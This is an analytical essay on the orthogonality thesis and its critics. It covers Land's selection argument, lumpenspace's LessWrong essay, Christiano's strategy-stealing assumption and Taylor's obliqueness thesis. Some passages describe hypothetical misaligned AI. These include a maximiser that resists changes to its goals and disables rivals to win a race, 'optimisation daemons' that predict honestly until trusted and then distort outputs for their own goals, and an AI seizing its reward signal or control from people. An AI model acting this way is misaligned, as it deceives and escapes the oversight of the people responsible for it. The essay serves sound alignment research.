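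If a model kept giving something up to learn useless facts, it would at least behave as though learning were worth something in itself. That would not be enough to establish the growth claim, which also requires that the model could not have become so capable otherwise. To test this, researchers would need to train two models in the same way, except that one learned early on to stop giving anything up for useless facts, and then see whether that model became less capable than the other.

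## A paperclip maximiser competing with an intelligence maximiser

Land argues in "Against Orthogonality" that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal, so competition will select for it. This claim doesn't depend on whether a mind can become highly intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake. Paperclip maximisers could be possible, and even easy to build, but competition might still eliminate them all in the long run.

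The argument is that a small difference in growth rates compounds over time. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources for growth, such as computers, energy and factories. An intelligence maximiser uses all of its resources to become more capable, and they grow by 10% a period. A paperclip maximiser uses some of its resources to make paperclips, so they grow by 9%. After 100 periods the intelligence maximiser has about 2.5 times as many resources as its rival, and after 500 periods nearly 100 times as many. If the two then fight over the same resources, the paperclip maximiser will probably lose.

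In the comments on *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack's post about Land, a reader sided with Land and added that people who don't want to maximise intelligence for its own sake "would do well to favor it anyway". But if intelligence is that useful whatever one wants, a paperclip maximiser can recognise this too, so it needn't settle for growing by 9%.

### How means become ends

Land expects useful drives such as self-improvement to become final values, through the overgrowth he sees in nature. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described a similar change in people. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money more than the things it buys. He thought the same of power and fame, and he used the comparison to explain how people can come to love virtue for its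 own sake.

His examples support Land's view of how final values arise, but not Land's view of which ones will. In 2026 a LessWrong contributor who posts as lumpenspace set out Land's side of the argument at length in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The essay proposes "the means that improves all means", which is intelligence, as the highest end. But money is also a means to nearly everything. If the most widely useful means became people's highest ends, nearly everyone who uses money would be a miser, but most people are happy to spend theirs on a holiday.

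Misers also show how competition can fail to favour those who accumulate most. A miser who pays for nothing except food and rent will probably die richer than his neighbours, but his heirs then spend the money on holidays. A machine that could copy itself exactly would have successors with the same goals, so Land's argument may apply better to machines than to people.

Like Land, lumpenspace points to how far people have departed from what evolution selected them for. They use birth control, build monasteries and care about dead strangers and fictional characters. An urge to explore the next valley has led them to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and a monkey's desire for status has led to category theory and "people ruining their lives over chess". On this view, general intelligence transforms the simple drives it starts with, so it would be odd for a superintelligence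 to go on wanting paperclips.

Simple drives can grow into something more elaborate, but birth control is an awkward example for an argument about selection. Selection favours people who leave more descendants, and people use contraception to have fewer. Over time, selection may make such people rare. If one group averages three children per couple, an equally large group averages 1.5, and children always follow their parents' example, the first group will outnumber the second by about 1,000 to one after ten generations. But this would favour people who want large families, and they need not place any special value on thinking.

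### The costs of keeping a narrow goal

lumpenspace concedes a good deal to the other side. Intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, strange minds are possible, and a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist in principle. What lumpenspace rejects is the expectation that a mind that reflects on itself, and improves itself again and again, will stay devoted to some simple goal it happened to pick up in training. Minds whose goals involve getting smarter, keeping their options open and understanding more of the world should have an advantage over it.

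Several commenters replied that hardly anyone holds the view the essay criticises. One agreed with most of the essay and said that the difficulty of keeping a goal through self-modification is central to the usual worry about AI, because good goals are hard to keep too. Another called the claim that competition makes every goal equally likely trivially false, and said the orthogonality thesis never implied it.

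In reply, lumpenspace cited a poll reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also criticises people for moving from the thesis to an expectation of "almost no relationship, if any". The poll's sample is small, but it suggests that the misreading exists beyond the specialists who objected to the essay. The commenter who agreed with most of the essay also had a substantive disagreement with it. They still saw a significant risk that a superintelligence would pursue a worthless goal, because selection isn't always the main thing that determines what a mind ultimately wants.

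How strongly selection acts depends on what a narrow goal costs. According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximiser that is to win must do at least five things:

- learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else;
- keep its concept of a paperclip usable as its picture of the world changes;
- go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them by accident;
- refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
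- defend its territory against rivals that pursue capability directly.

An intelligence maximiser also has to learn science and defend its territory, so neither task puts the paperclip maximiser at a disadvantage. Discovering that its goal arose by accident need not put it at a disadvantage either. It seems contradictory to lumpenspace that a mind could be reflective enough to conquer the world but never notice that its goal is an artefact of training. A commenter answered that the mind would notice and not care, just as the commenter knew that evolution had produced their own values by accident and still cared about them. Similarly, a father who reads that natural selection explains his love for his daughter doesn't usually love her less.

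Keeping the concept of a paperclip and guarding the goal are more likely to take a lot of resources. lumpenspace compares the work to a tax, because the maximiser has to keep translating between fundamental physics and a human idea of bent wire. It also needs computing power to check that each new version of itself still aims to make paperclips. But an intelligence maximiser has to check its new versions too, and intelligence is hard to define. When computer scientists designed agents to seek surprise, the agents got stuck on random noise. The work affects the competition only to the extent that one goal takes more resources to keep than the other.

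### Waiting to make paperclips

A competent paperclip maximiser wouldn't make paperclips while it was still competing with an intelligence maximiser. Suppose one unit of its resources makes one paperclip. If it instead invests that unit at 10% per period for 100 periods, it will have nearly 13,800 units, so it should wait unless it cares how soon the paperclips exist.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser starts with 1,000 units. If it grows by 9% and turns the other 1% into paperclips each period, then converts everything it owns after period 100, it will make about 6.1 million paperclips. If it makes none until the end, it will grow by 10% each period and make about 13.8 million. So the maximiser that fell behind at 9% was also bad at maximising paperclips. A patient one grows as fast as the intelligence maximiser, and an observer might be unable to tell them apart until the competition was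 over.

lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computing power "for now" without valuing them for their own sake. The essay's reply is that this doesn't show whether the goal will survive long reflection and problems nobody foresaw. If it does survive, the gap between the two AIs comes entirely from the extra cost of keeping it. The table shows how many times larger the intelligence maximiser would be for various costs, if it grows by 10% a period.

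| Extra cost of keeping the paperclip goal | Size ratio after 100 periods | Size ratio after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of resources, once, at the start | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 percentage points of growth each period | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 percentage points of growth each period | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 1 percentage point of growth each period | 2.5 | 9,250 |

A one-off loss hardly matters, but even a slightly lower growth rate decides the race if the race lasts long enough. Growth can't continue at a steady rate forever, though. One kilogram of machinery that grew by 10% a period would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way after 1,000 periods. By then, the intelligence maximiser would be only 10% ahead if the paperclip maximiser's growth rate had been 0.01 percentage points lower. If the gap had been one percentage point, the paperclip maximiser would have almost nothing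 by comparison. The dispute is therefore about how much slower the paperclip maximiser would grow, which nobody has measured.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers people competing with AIs that don't share their values. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. He uses this as a premise for other arguments and doesn't claim to have proved it. If it also holds between AIs, a paperclip maximiser can copy whatever makes an intelligence maximiser grow and use the influence it gains to make paperclips.

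Wei Dai doubted that people could do this. They make mistakes, and they may not understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. Many also care less about the distant future than an AI might. Christiano thought this last difference might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works. The one-off loss in the table is similar. Dai answered that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. A paperclip maximiser that is as clever as its rival and as concerned with the long run has none of these weaknesses, so the assumption is more plausible for it than for people.

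Copying a competitor is harder for anyone who cares about how they win. A company that plans to give all its profits to charity in fifty years can compete exactly as a greedy company would until then, but one that refuses to dump waste in rivers has to pay more to dispose of it every year. Land's argument does have force against scruples like this, and much of human morality consists of them. A paperclip maximiser has no scruples, because it doesn't mind what it does on the way to making paperclips.

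Waiting to make paperclips stops being worthwhile at some point. Otherwise, Land could object that a maximiser that always waits never makes a paperclip, and so has in practice become an intelligence maximiser. Suppose that in each period there is a 2% risk that the maximiser loses everything. While it grows by 10% per period, a unit it keeps will be worth 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078 units on average in the next period, so it waits. Once growth has fallen to 2%, the average is 1.02 × 0.98, just under 1, so it starts making paperclips. Growth has to fall eventually, because the maximiser will run out of new matter to use.

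One commenter sympathetic to Land called such a maximiser an "edge case" for his theory, since it has the will to think for most of its existence but puts a limit on it. The commenter read Land as saying that the will to think must be a drive that no other drive can defeat, though it need not in principle be a final value. That reading makes Land's position easier to defend, but also much closer to Bostrom's.

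### Spreading through the universe

Colonising space would be a very long race between the two maximisers. Writers on the subject have compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives with one that only wants to spread as fast as it can, and their reasoning also applies to paperclips. Suppose each maximiser sends out probes that travel to a star, build more probes there and send them on. Each probe has to carry an enormous amount of information about navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to make paperclips once there is nowhere left to go might add one part in a billion to that information, which is itself only a small part of the probe's load.

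If the instruction slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Collisions with dust and other accidents would make far more difference. The figures are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the result much.

In an endless universe full of unclaimed stars, even this delay would matter, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But our universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies are receding too quickly for any probe to reach. Selection therefore has only a limited time to favour the faster probes.

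The instruction also need not degrade as the probes copy themselves. Animals pass on many small genetic errors, but a computer can store several copies of the same information and compare them. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of its goal and checks them every year, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks. The chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about three in a trillion. Comparing copies protects the goal against accidental changes, but not against a mind that decides to rewrite it.

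A patient paperclip maximiser is most vulnerable when it finally turns its factories into paperclips, because a rival that has kept arming itself could arrive and melt them down. A civilisation that wanted happy lives would be better off, since nobody can undo past happiness. If defence is much easier than attack over interstellar distances, the maximiser can keep enough weapons to protect its territory and turn the rest into paperclips. If attack is easier, it may have to keep arming itself indefinitely, and competition would then prevent it from acting on its final value.

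### When thinking doesn't pay

So far, the intelligence maximiser's goal has not slowed its growth. But if it values intelligence for its own sake, it will sometimes learn things that don't help it grow. Suppose it devotes enough resources to beautiful but useless mathematics to reduce its growth from 10% to 9.5% per period. After 100 periods, a patient paperclip maximiser will be nearly 1.6 times as large.

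Research that looks useless sometimes turns out to be valuable, so an intelligence maximiser may recover some of the resources it spends on curiosity. But a paperclip maximiser can also gamble on research. If a project uses one unit of resources and has a 1% chance of returning 300, it returns three on average, and both AIs will pursue it. They choose differently only when they expect a project to return less than it uses. An intelligence maximiser will pursue some of these projects for the knowledge, and on average it will fall behind as a result. It gains an advantage only if both AIs tend to underestimate what such research is worth, as young minds may well do.

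Another LessWrong commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any thinking that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. More intelligence has repeatedly given living things access to new sources of energy, but there may not always be another source to find. Once there isn't, the best competitor might be a fairly stupid probe that copies itself and consumes whatever it lands on.

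Land's defenders replied that their opponents bear the burden of proof, since the cleverest species on Earth controls far more energy than any other. They added that a civilisation with more probes but a worse military strategy could easily lose. These are good reasons to expect winners to be intelligent, but not to expect them to value intelligence for its own sake, because a mind that thought only when thinking helped it to spread would do at least as well.

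A commenter wrote that ants, though simple, are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings so well, and that small machines that reproduced using few resources and took useful mechanisms from each other might outcompete very clever ones. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment "on a whim" in ways they couldn't adapt to.

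That is a little too confident, because in 1957 the United States government began a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants, spread insecticide over millions of acres, and failed. Still, people and ants mostly live on different things, so the success of ants is weak evidence about who would win a direct contest between simple minds and clever ones, and better evidence that such contests are often avoidable. According to the selection claim, minds that put intelligence first displace all the others, but clever and simple creatures have lived side by side under natural competition for millions of years.

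### A race with one winner

Selection takes time, and one AI might win before selection has had much effect. If the paperclip maximiser's growth rate is always one percentage point lower, the intelligence maximiser needs about 76 periods to double in size relative to its rival. A paperclip maximiser that started twice as large would be ahead until then, and could win despite its slower growth if it used that time to disable the intelligence maximiser.

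lumpenspace calls this possibility "the real crux". A world in which one agency makes all the highest decisions is known as a singleton, a term of Bostrom's. lumpenspace argues that even a singleton can't stop thinking, because it has to repair itself, watch for threats it can't fully predict and control its own descendants. In the comments lumpenspace compared it with Rome and the British Empire, which each dominated the world they knew, then stagnated and broke up into parts that went back to competing.

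These are good reasons for a singleton to stay intelligent, but a paperclip maximiser could do all of this for the sake of paperclips. Having no rivals also makes a narrow goal much easier to keep. During a race, a mind that gives up one percentage point of growth to guard its goal may end up with nothing, whereas after the race it would only make somewhat fewer paperclips. An AI could also restore an earlier version of itself if it found that its goal had changed. No empire could do this, and each generation of its officials had to train the next.

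However, competition might begin again inside the singleton. Suppose it runs a million copies of itself and gives more computing power to those that get the most done. A copy that cares slightly more about expanding its own department than about paperclips may get more computing power than the others, and if the singleton then makes more copies of that one, the new goal will spread. To prevent this, the singleton would have to keep checking what its copies want, as well as what they achieve, for as long as it existed. Perhaps no mind could do that, but an intelligence maximiser would have the same problem with copies that preferred expansion to intelligence.

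### Evidence that could settle it

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* includes a list of observations that would count against its argument or make it less reassuring:

- As models become more capable, they keep the literal goals of their training through large changes in how they understand the world.
- AIs that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
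- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- A singleton locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

Researchers can't settle much of this by studying present language models, partly because nobody knows what final goals, if any, training has given them. Of the five, the contest between agents would be the easiest to arrange. Researchers could put two equally capable agents in the same complicated world, reward one for gaining information and the other for a narrow score, and let them compete for resources. The agent with the narrow goal would have to be able to plan far enough ahead to invest first and score later, since otherwise the experiment would only show that impatient agents lose.

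lumpenspace also expects winning agents to devote more and more of their behaviour to becoming more intelligent. A patient paperclip maximiser would do the same until the end of the race, so this prediction could come true without helping to decide between the two sides.

### Whether the winner's values are good

Even if intelligence maximisers won, their victory might not be good. lumpenspace doesn't promise that they would be kind to humans, but doubts that a universe without human values would be worthless. If value consists of richer thought, understanding and beauty, human brains may not be the only things that can produce it. In the comments, lumpenspace went further, calling paperclips "dead residue" and describing the growth of intelligence as the only known process that can create new value.

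Many people would agree that a universe full of thought is better than one full of paperclips, but because of what each universe contains, regardless of which is more likely to come about. If the stupid self-copying probes won, an admirer of Land who measured value by success in competition would have to call a universe full of them good. An admirer who didn't measure value that way would need some other reason to value intelligence.

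The goal of increasing intelligence also leaves many choices open. As one commenter pointed out, there are endless kinds of mathematics to explore and endless ways for a mind to grow. Minds could become equally clever whether they were friends or tortured one another. Anyone who would rather they were friends values something besides intelligence, and needn't give up that value even if friendship turned out to be a competitive disadvantage.

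## What is left of the orthogonality thesis

Land's claim that intelligent minds must put intelligence first is hard to defend, but intelligence may still affect a mind's goals. In a September 2024 essay, Taylor argues against the orthogonality thesis without relying on Land, and defends obliqueness, her position between Land's and Bostrom's.

### Three positions

Land writes of a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals but never states it as a thesis, so Taylor wrote one for him: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases." Land would expect that point to be intelligence itself. Someone who believes that there are moral facts, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would act on them, might expect it to be goodness.

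The first part of Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that the convergence thesis and strong orthogonality are both false. The second is that agents don't tend to divide neatly into values, which more thinking doesn't change, and beliefs, which more thinking brings to a single answer. Some of what is in a mind changes with thought but doesn't converge across all minds. She summarizes this as "increasing intelligence tends to lead to value changes but not total value convergence".

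Suppose two minds care about both learning and paperclips. Learning has 10% of the weight in one mind's decisions and 90% in the other's. Both then become vastly more intelligent. If intelligence has no bearing on values, learning's weights will still be 10% and 90%. If Land is right, both will be close to 100%. On Taylor's view they might be 45% and 80%, so both minds have changed but still disagree. Weak orthogonality is compatible with this result, because it requires only that some mind could become that intelligent and keep its original weights.

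Taylor reads strong orthogonality as the claim that a computer program for an intelligent agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a description of its goal. She objects that the descriptions of some goals can reuse parts of the agent's mind. A mind that thinks in terms of abstract algebra may need only a short addition to value algebra. Suppose the addition takes 20 bits, while a definition of a paperclip takes 50. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in the formula for AIXI, the mind that values algebra starts out about a billion times as probable as the paperclip maximiser.

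An orthogonalist can answer that a mind clever enough to run factories already has the concept of a paperclip, so its goal only needs to refer to that concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, whichever concept it is, so the gap disappears for any goal that the mind's own concepts can express. Engineers also don't make AIs by drawing short programs at random. Taylor thinks very intelligent minds will probably stop using the concept of a paperclip, and her objection is stronger if they do.

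### Consistency and intelligence

No real machine can fully obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Three hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 2 × 10^90 ways, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an agent can't check that its preferences among all the situations it might face are consistent. Taylor argues that unintelligent agents will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences, while highly intelligent ones will become more consistent, partly because others could exploit them if they didn't. If so, intelligence and values are not independent.

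How much this matters depends on whether the inconsistency is in an agent's goal or only in its choices. Suppose a robot wants as many paperclips as possible and must choose between 17 boxes of 23 paperclips and 19 boxes of 21. If it can't multiply, it may take the first lot, which has 391 paperclips, over the second, which has 399. Tomorrow it may choose the other way. Teaching it to multiply would make its choices consistent without changing its goal.

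People's inconsistencies often go deeper. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of winning $1 billion or losing $1,000. Many people would refuse the first bet but think it absurd to refuse the second. Someone who learns of the proof has to change her attitude to one of the bets or stop maximising expected utility, and no further fact about the world determines which she should do. Taylor has cases like this in mind when she argues that people who think more notice more connections between the things they value, and adjust their values to fit.

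An agent that becomes consistent can still want almost anything. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong points out that one can always make an agent stupider, so the thesis's real claim is that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal. Given Taylor's argument, Armstrong has to add that the goal must be consistent, which rules out some odd preferences but not the goal of making paperclips.

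She also points out that different pairs of probabilities and utilities can produce the same choices. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, she thinks it probably affects values too. She considers this a weaker argument, and it is, because it concerns only what an observer can infer from an agent's choices, not how the agent works inside.

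Taylor doubts that human brains divide neatly into beliefs and values. People acquire many of the values they act on through language, and what they say about their values changes as they learn and argue. This is a good reason to doubt that a person's values stay fixed while her intelligence grows, but it is evidence only about people. Bostrom had already allowed for minds so alien that nothing in them works like a belief or a desire. He wrote that the orthogonality thesis would still hold if someone could build such a mind to pursue any given goal.

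### A market in unproved theorems

Taylor's main model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, which she helped to develop at MIRI. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The ideal agent of standard probability theory doesn't need such probabilities, because it already knows every theorem. But a limited reasoner that hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi should think there is about a 10% chance that the digit is 7.

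"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 10% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps publishing results. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading with it while risking only a limited amount.

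This condition forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose it kept pricing the statement "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for distant digits of pi. A trader could sell it a share for each digit and would pay out $1 on about one share in ten. The trader would average a profit of 5 cents a share, or about $5,000 after 100,000 sales. To avoid endless losses, the reasoner has to bring its price close to 10 cents, and it can do so long before anyone calculates the digits.

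The probability it assigns to any single statement must also settle over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the reason. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, and the 20-cent profits would add up without limit.

Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets), can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory. The price of such a statement also settles, but strictly between $0 and $1. One logical inductor might settle on 30 cents and another on 80, and running them longer would never make them agree.

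These prices still constrain each other. If shares paid out only when someone found a proof, an undecidable statement and its negation would both be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by considering every assignment of true or false to the statements that is consistent with the logic. In the long run, a statement and its negation must therefore cost $1 together. If they cost 30 and 50 cents, a trader could buy both for 80 cents and be sure that the pair was worth $1.

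Taylor takes this as evidence against the convergence thesis, since even unlimited thought leaves some opinions open. But the open opinions don't behave like a fixed utility function. Suppose the reasoner prices one undecidable statement at 60 cents and another at 30, and the theorem prover then shows that the first implies the second. The first can no longer cost more than the second, so perhaps both end up at 45 cents. Thinking has changed both opinions without proving either statement. The reasoner also can't set the undecidable statements aside and treat them as its values, because it is hard to know in advance which ones they are.

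The analogy with values is limited because logical induction has no goals, so it can't show directly what thinking does to them. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it "is not a decision-making algorithm" and call it impractical. Its prices settle, but this shows only that one reasoner eventually stops changing its mind. Even two reasoners that agreed on every fact could differ in their values, like the two agents of which one counted each paperclip as +1 and the other as −1.

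An engineer could also give a logical inductor a fixed rule, such as one point per paperclip. Further thought would change its estimates of how many paperclips a plan yields, but not the rule. Taylor imagines a different design, in which "outcome A is better than outcome B" is one more statement to which the inductor assigns a probability. Thinking would change that agent's goals, but only because someone chose to build it that way. Her case is stronger if the agent stops believing in the things the rule mentions, because then the rule can't stay fixed.

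### When a goal no longer fits the world

An agent's ontology is its account of what exists. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan for its goal until it restates that goal in the new ontology.

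De Blanc's worked example is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The most natural restatement of its goal is that it should still stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc mentions another, which he finds less plausible, in which the agent should stand one step short of the end, at the fourth place from the left.

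To choose between restatements, de Blanc looks for a translation that lets each model of the corridor predict what happens in the other. If the agent steps left in the five-place corridor, we should be able to translate its position into the four-place model, work out the step there and translate the answer back. He had a program adjust the translation to minimize the errors in predicting both the agent's position and what it would see. The table shows the best result of ten runs. The third column gives the utilities for de Blanc's goal. The last column gives the utilities under the same translation for a different agent, which wanted to stand in the third place from the left.

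| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was the third place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second agent goes to the fourth place. "Third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" described the same place in the old corridor, so nothing in the agent's goal distinguished them. They describe different places in the new corridor, and the translation matches the second description. A programmer who had meant the first would be disappointed, even though the agent made no error about the corridor.

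The program also found several other translations that no small change would improve, depending on where it started. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. Taylor has thought about the problem for some time, finds the existing solutions unsatisfying, and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. She thinks solving it requires unnatural "warps" to make a new picture of the world line up with an old one.

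Real crises can be milder than this suggests. Physicists have a definition of temperature that works in quantum theory, and thermometers still measure it. The evidence that leads an agent to a new theory often also shows how the old concepts fit into it. The concept of a paperclip is harder to carry over, because paperclips don't appear in any law of physics. Suppose every paperclip in the factory where a maximiser learned its goal weighed one gram and could hold ten sheets of paper. "Make as many objects of this shape as possible" and "make as many objects that can hold ten sheets as possible" fit that experience equally well. Once the maximiser can build things atom by atom, it would pursue the first goal by making microscopic clips. If each weighs a billionth of a gram, a kilogram of steel yields a trillion of them, instead of a thousand ordinary ones.

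People face the same problem. A woman who tends the family graves to please her ancestors' spirits might stop believing in spirits. She could then stop tending the graves, tend them for their own sake, or decide that what matters is doing what her ancestors would have wanted. All three are consistent with what she did before. Wei Dai, who discussed such cases in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), thinks people mostly avoid the problem in physics by keeping their everyday picture of the world and consulting the new theory only when they need it. For example, a man who learns that his chair is mostly empty space still wants it to be comfortable.

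Some goals need no translation. AIXI's goal is defined by its reward signal, and the signals an agent receives stay the same when it changes its theory of what causes them. This helps Land's case, since "predict my observations better" has the same advantage and is at least related to wanting intelligence. But de Blanc dislikes such goals because people who build an AI usually care about the world outside it, and an AI that wants a signal may take control of it. Goals unrelated to learning, such as wanting to see the colour blue, also have this advantage.

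### A subsystem with plans of its own

In another argument, Taylor considers engineers who take the separation of fact and value literally and build an AI with one part that forms beliefs and another that holds the goal. To form good beliefs, the first part may search through a huge number of programs and give more influence to those that predict well. One of those programs might be an agent with its own goal.

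Similarly, an investment adviser could give a family honest advice for ten years so that they let her manage their fortune, then steal it. They would have trusted her because her record was real. A program could likewise predict accurately until the AI relied on it, then distort its predictions so that the AI's actions served the program's goal. Researchers call such subsystems optimisation daemons.

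Taylor's examples suggest that an agent may not keep the goal its designers wrote down, even if it never reconsiders that goal. They are mostly thought experiments about idealised designs, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice. They also don't support convergence, since a daemon could want almost anything. The risk of losing the intended goal makes it harder to build a reliable paperclip maximiser, but equally hard to build a machine that reliably wants people to be happy. A difficulty that applies to every goal alike doesn't refute strong orthogonality, which is only the claim that strange goals bring no special difficulty.

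### What orthogonalists can reply

Yudkowsky defended strong orthogonality by arguing that people could easily plan to make paperclips if an alien paid for them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same. Taylor largely accepts this but thinks it also supports her side. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a strange belief, that an alien will pay for paperclips, because they would find it awkward to imagine a strange final value. His story therefore relies on the same exchange between beliefs and values as her argument against him. She would move the payment to the far future or another universe, so that nobody ever sees the money and the belief works more like a final value. As people in that story became more intelligent, they would change their minds about which aliens are honest and what the aliens will count as a paperclip, and so they would act differently.

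Only half of this reply applies to a real paperclip maximiser. It wants paperclips whether or not anyone pays, so it has no reason to worry whether an alien will keep a promise. But it does have to decide what counts as a paperclip. The people in the story could ask the alien, but if the maximiser wasn't built with an answer, it can't get one from planning alone.

One commenter on Taylor's essay argued that weak orthogonality survives all of her points, because for any consistent goal that uses concepts close to reality, some course of learning or design should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal. The commenter thought only the daemons threatened this, and was confident that engineers could design a kind of immune system against them. Nobody has shown that they could, but weak orthogonality requires only that such a design be possible, and none of Taylor's arguments rules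 it out. She doesn't claim to refute the weak form, though she thinks it is in doubt for goals that are inconsistent or have no sensible meaning in a realistic ontology.

| Taylor's argument | Effect on weak orthogonality | Effect on strong orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents become more consistent | Excludes inconsistent goals | Excludes inconsistent goals |
| Beliefs and values can stand in for each other | None | Weak evidence against it |
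| Logical inductors revise their opinions on undecidable statements, and different inductors can settle on different ones | None | Counts against it if a goal depends on such opinions |
| Learning changes the concepts that goals use | Excludes goals that no longer mean anything | Counts against it, because some goals translate more easily than others |
| Subsystems can acquire goals of their own | None, if a safe design is possible | Little, because every goal is at risk |

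The convergence thesis does worse. Logical induction counts against it, and the other arguments show at most that minds change, not that they converge.

### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have a different objection. They doubt that the paperclip maximiser can be used, as it usually is, to argue that AI might destroy humanity, though they don't deny that such a machine is possible. The argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise requires general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

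The objection is good if general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. People can ask this, and a machine that could think about everything people think about could ask it too. An orthogonalist who describes a superintelligence as better than humans at everything can't then leave out reflection on goals.

However, a machine doesn't seem to need to be good at every kind of thinking to take control from people. One that was far better than people at science, strategy, business and persuasion could do it, and these are all skills at achieving goals. Bostrom similarly warns that a system could fall short of philosophers' standards for full rationality and still be very powerful. On this reply, both premises can use the instrumental sense of "intelligence", and the argument is valid.

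The machine might also ask whether paperclips are worth making. It needs some standard to answer the question, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will conclude that they are. A swindler may understand moral philosophy well and use it to gain people's trust. Müller and Cannon's objection has more force against a machine whose goal is vague. When its concepts change, such a machine has to decide what its goal now means, and skill at achieving goals isn't enough to decide which goal to achieve.

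### What this means for alignment

Weak orthogonality survives, so machines at any level of intelligence could have dangerous goals, and nobody can rely on intelligence alone to make a machine kind. Obliqueness is little more reassuring, because if thinking changes a machine's values without bringing them close to human values, the result may be as bad for people as a fixed desire for paperclips.

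The arguments are much less useful for judging how likely dangerous goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls "orthogonality" a poor name because the word has no natural statistical meaning. Bostrom thought it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than a human-like set of values. To predict what a superintelligence will want, he suggested looking at which goals its designers can build into it, any human mind it copies, and the aims that help with almost any goal.

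If obliqueness is true, one would also need to know how thinking changes values, and how strongly. Full orthogonality would be an angle of 90 degrees between intelligence and values. Taylor guesses that the angle is about 3 degrees, which would mean that values depend almost entirely on intelligence, but she admits that it is unclear what this number means. The commenter who defended weak orthogonality suspected that the angle was more like 60 degrees. There is no way to measure it, so neither figure can be used as a forecast.

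Taylor's arguments matter most to the question of whether designers can fix a goal in advance. They would have to specify both the goal and how the machine should restate it in terms nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc hoped that designers could write a translation rule for many possible ontologies before switching the machine on. If that worked, the machine would have a complete utility function from the start, and nothing it learned would change it. Without such a rule, the outcome is hard to predict. According to *Ontological Crisis*, an article on the forum's wiki, the machine might lose its ability to understand the world and become harmless, or it might re-evaluate its preferences and become very dangerous. Its makers might or might not notice the change in time to correct it.

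Even an agent that guards its goals may simplify them. Bostrom points out that storing part of a utility function uses resources, so an agent has reason to delete a part that will almost certainly never matter. An agent could therefore delete a rule that protects people in some extremely rare emergency without changing what it thinks about people.

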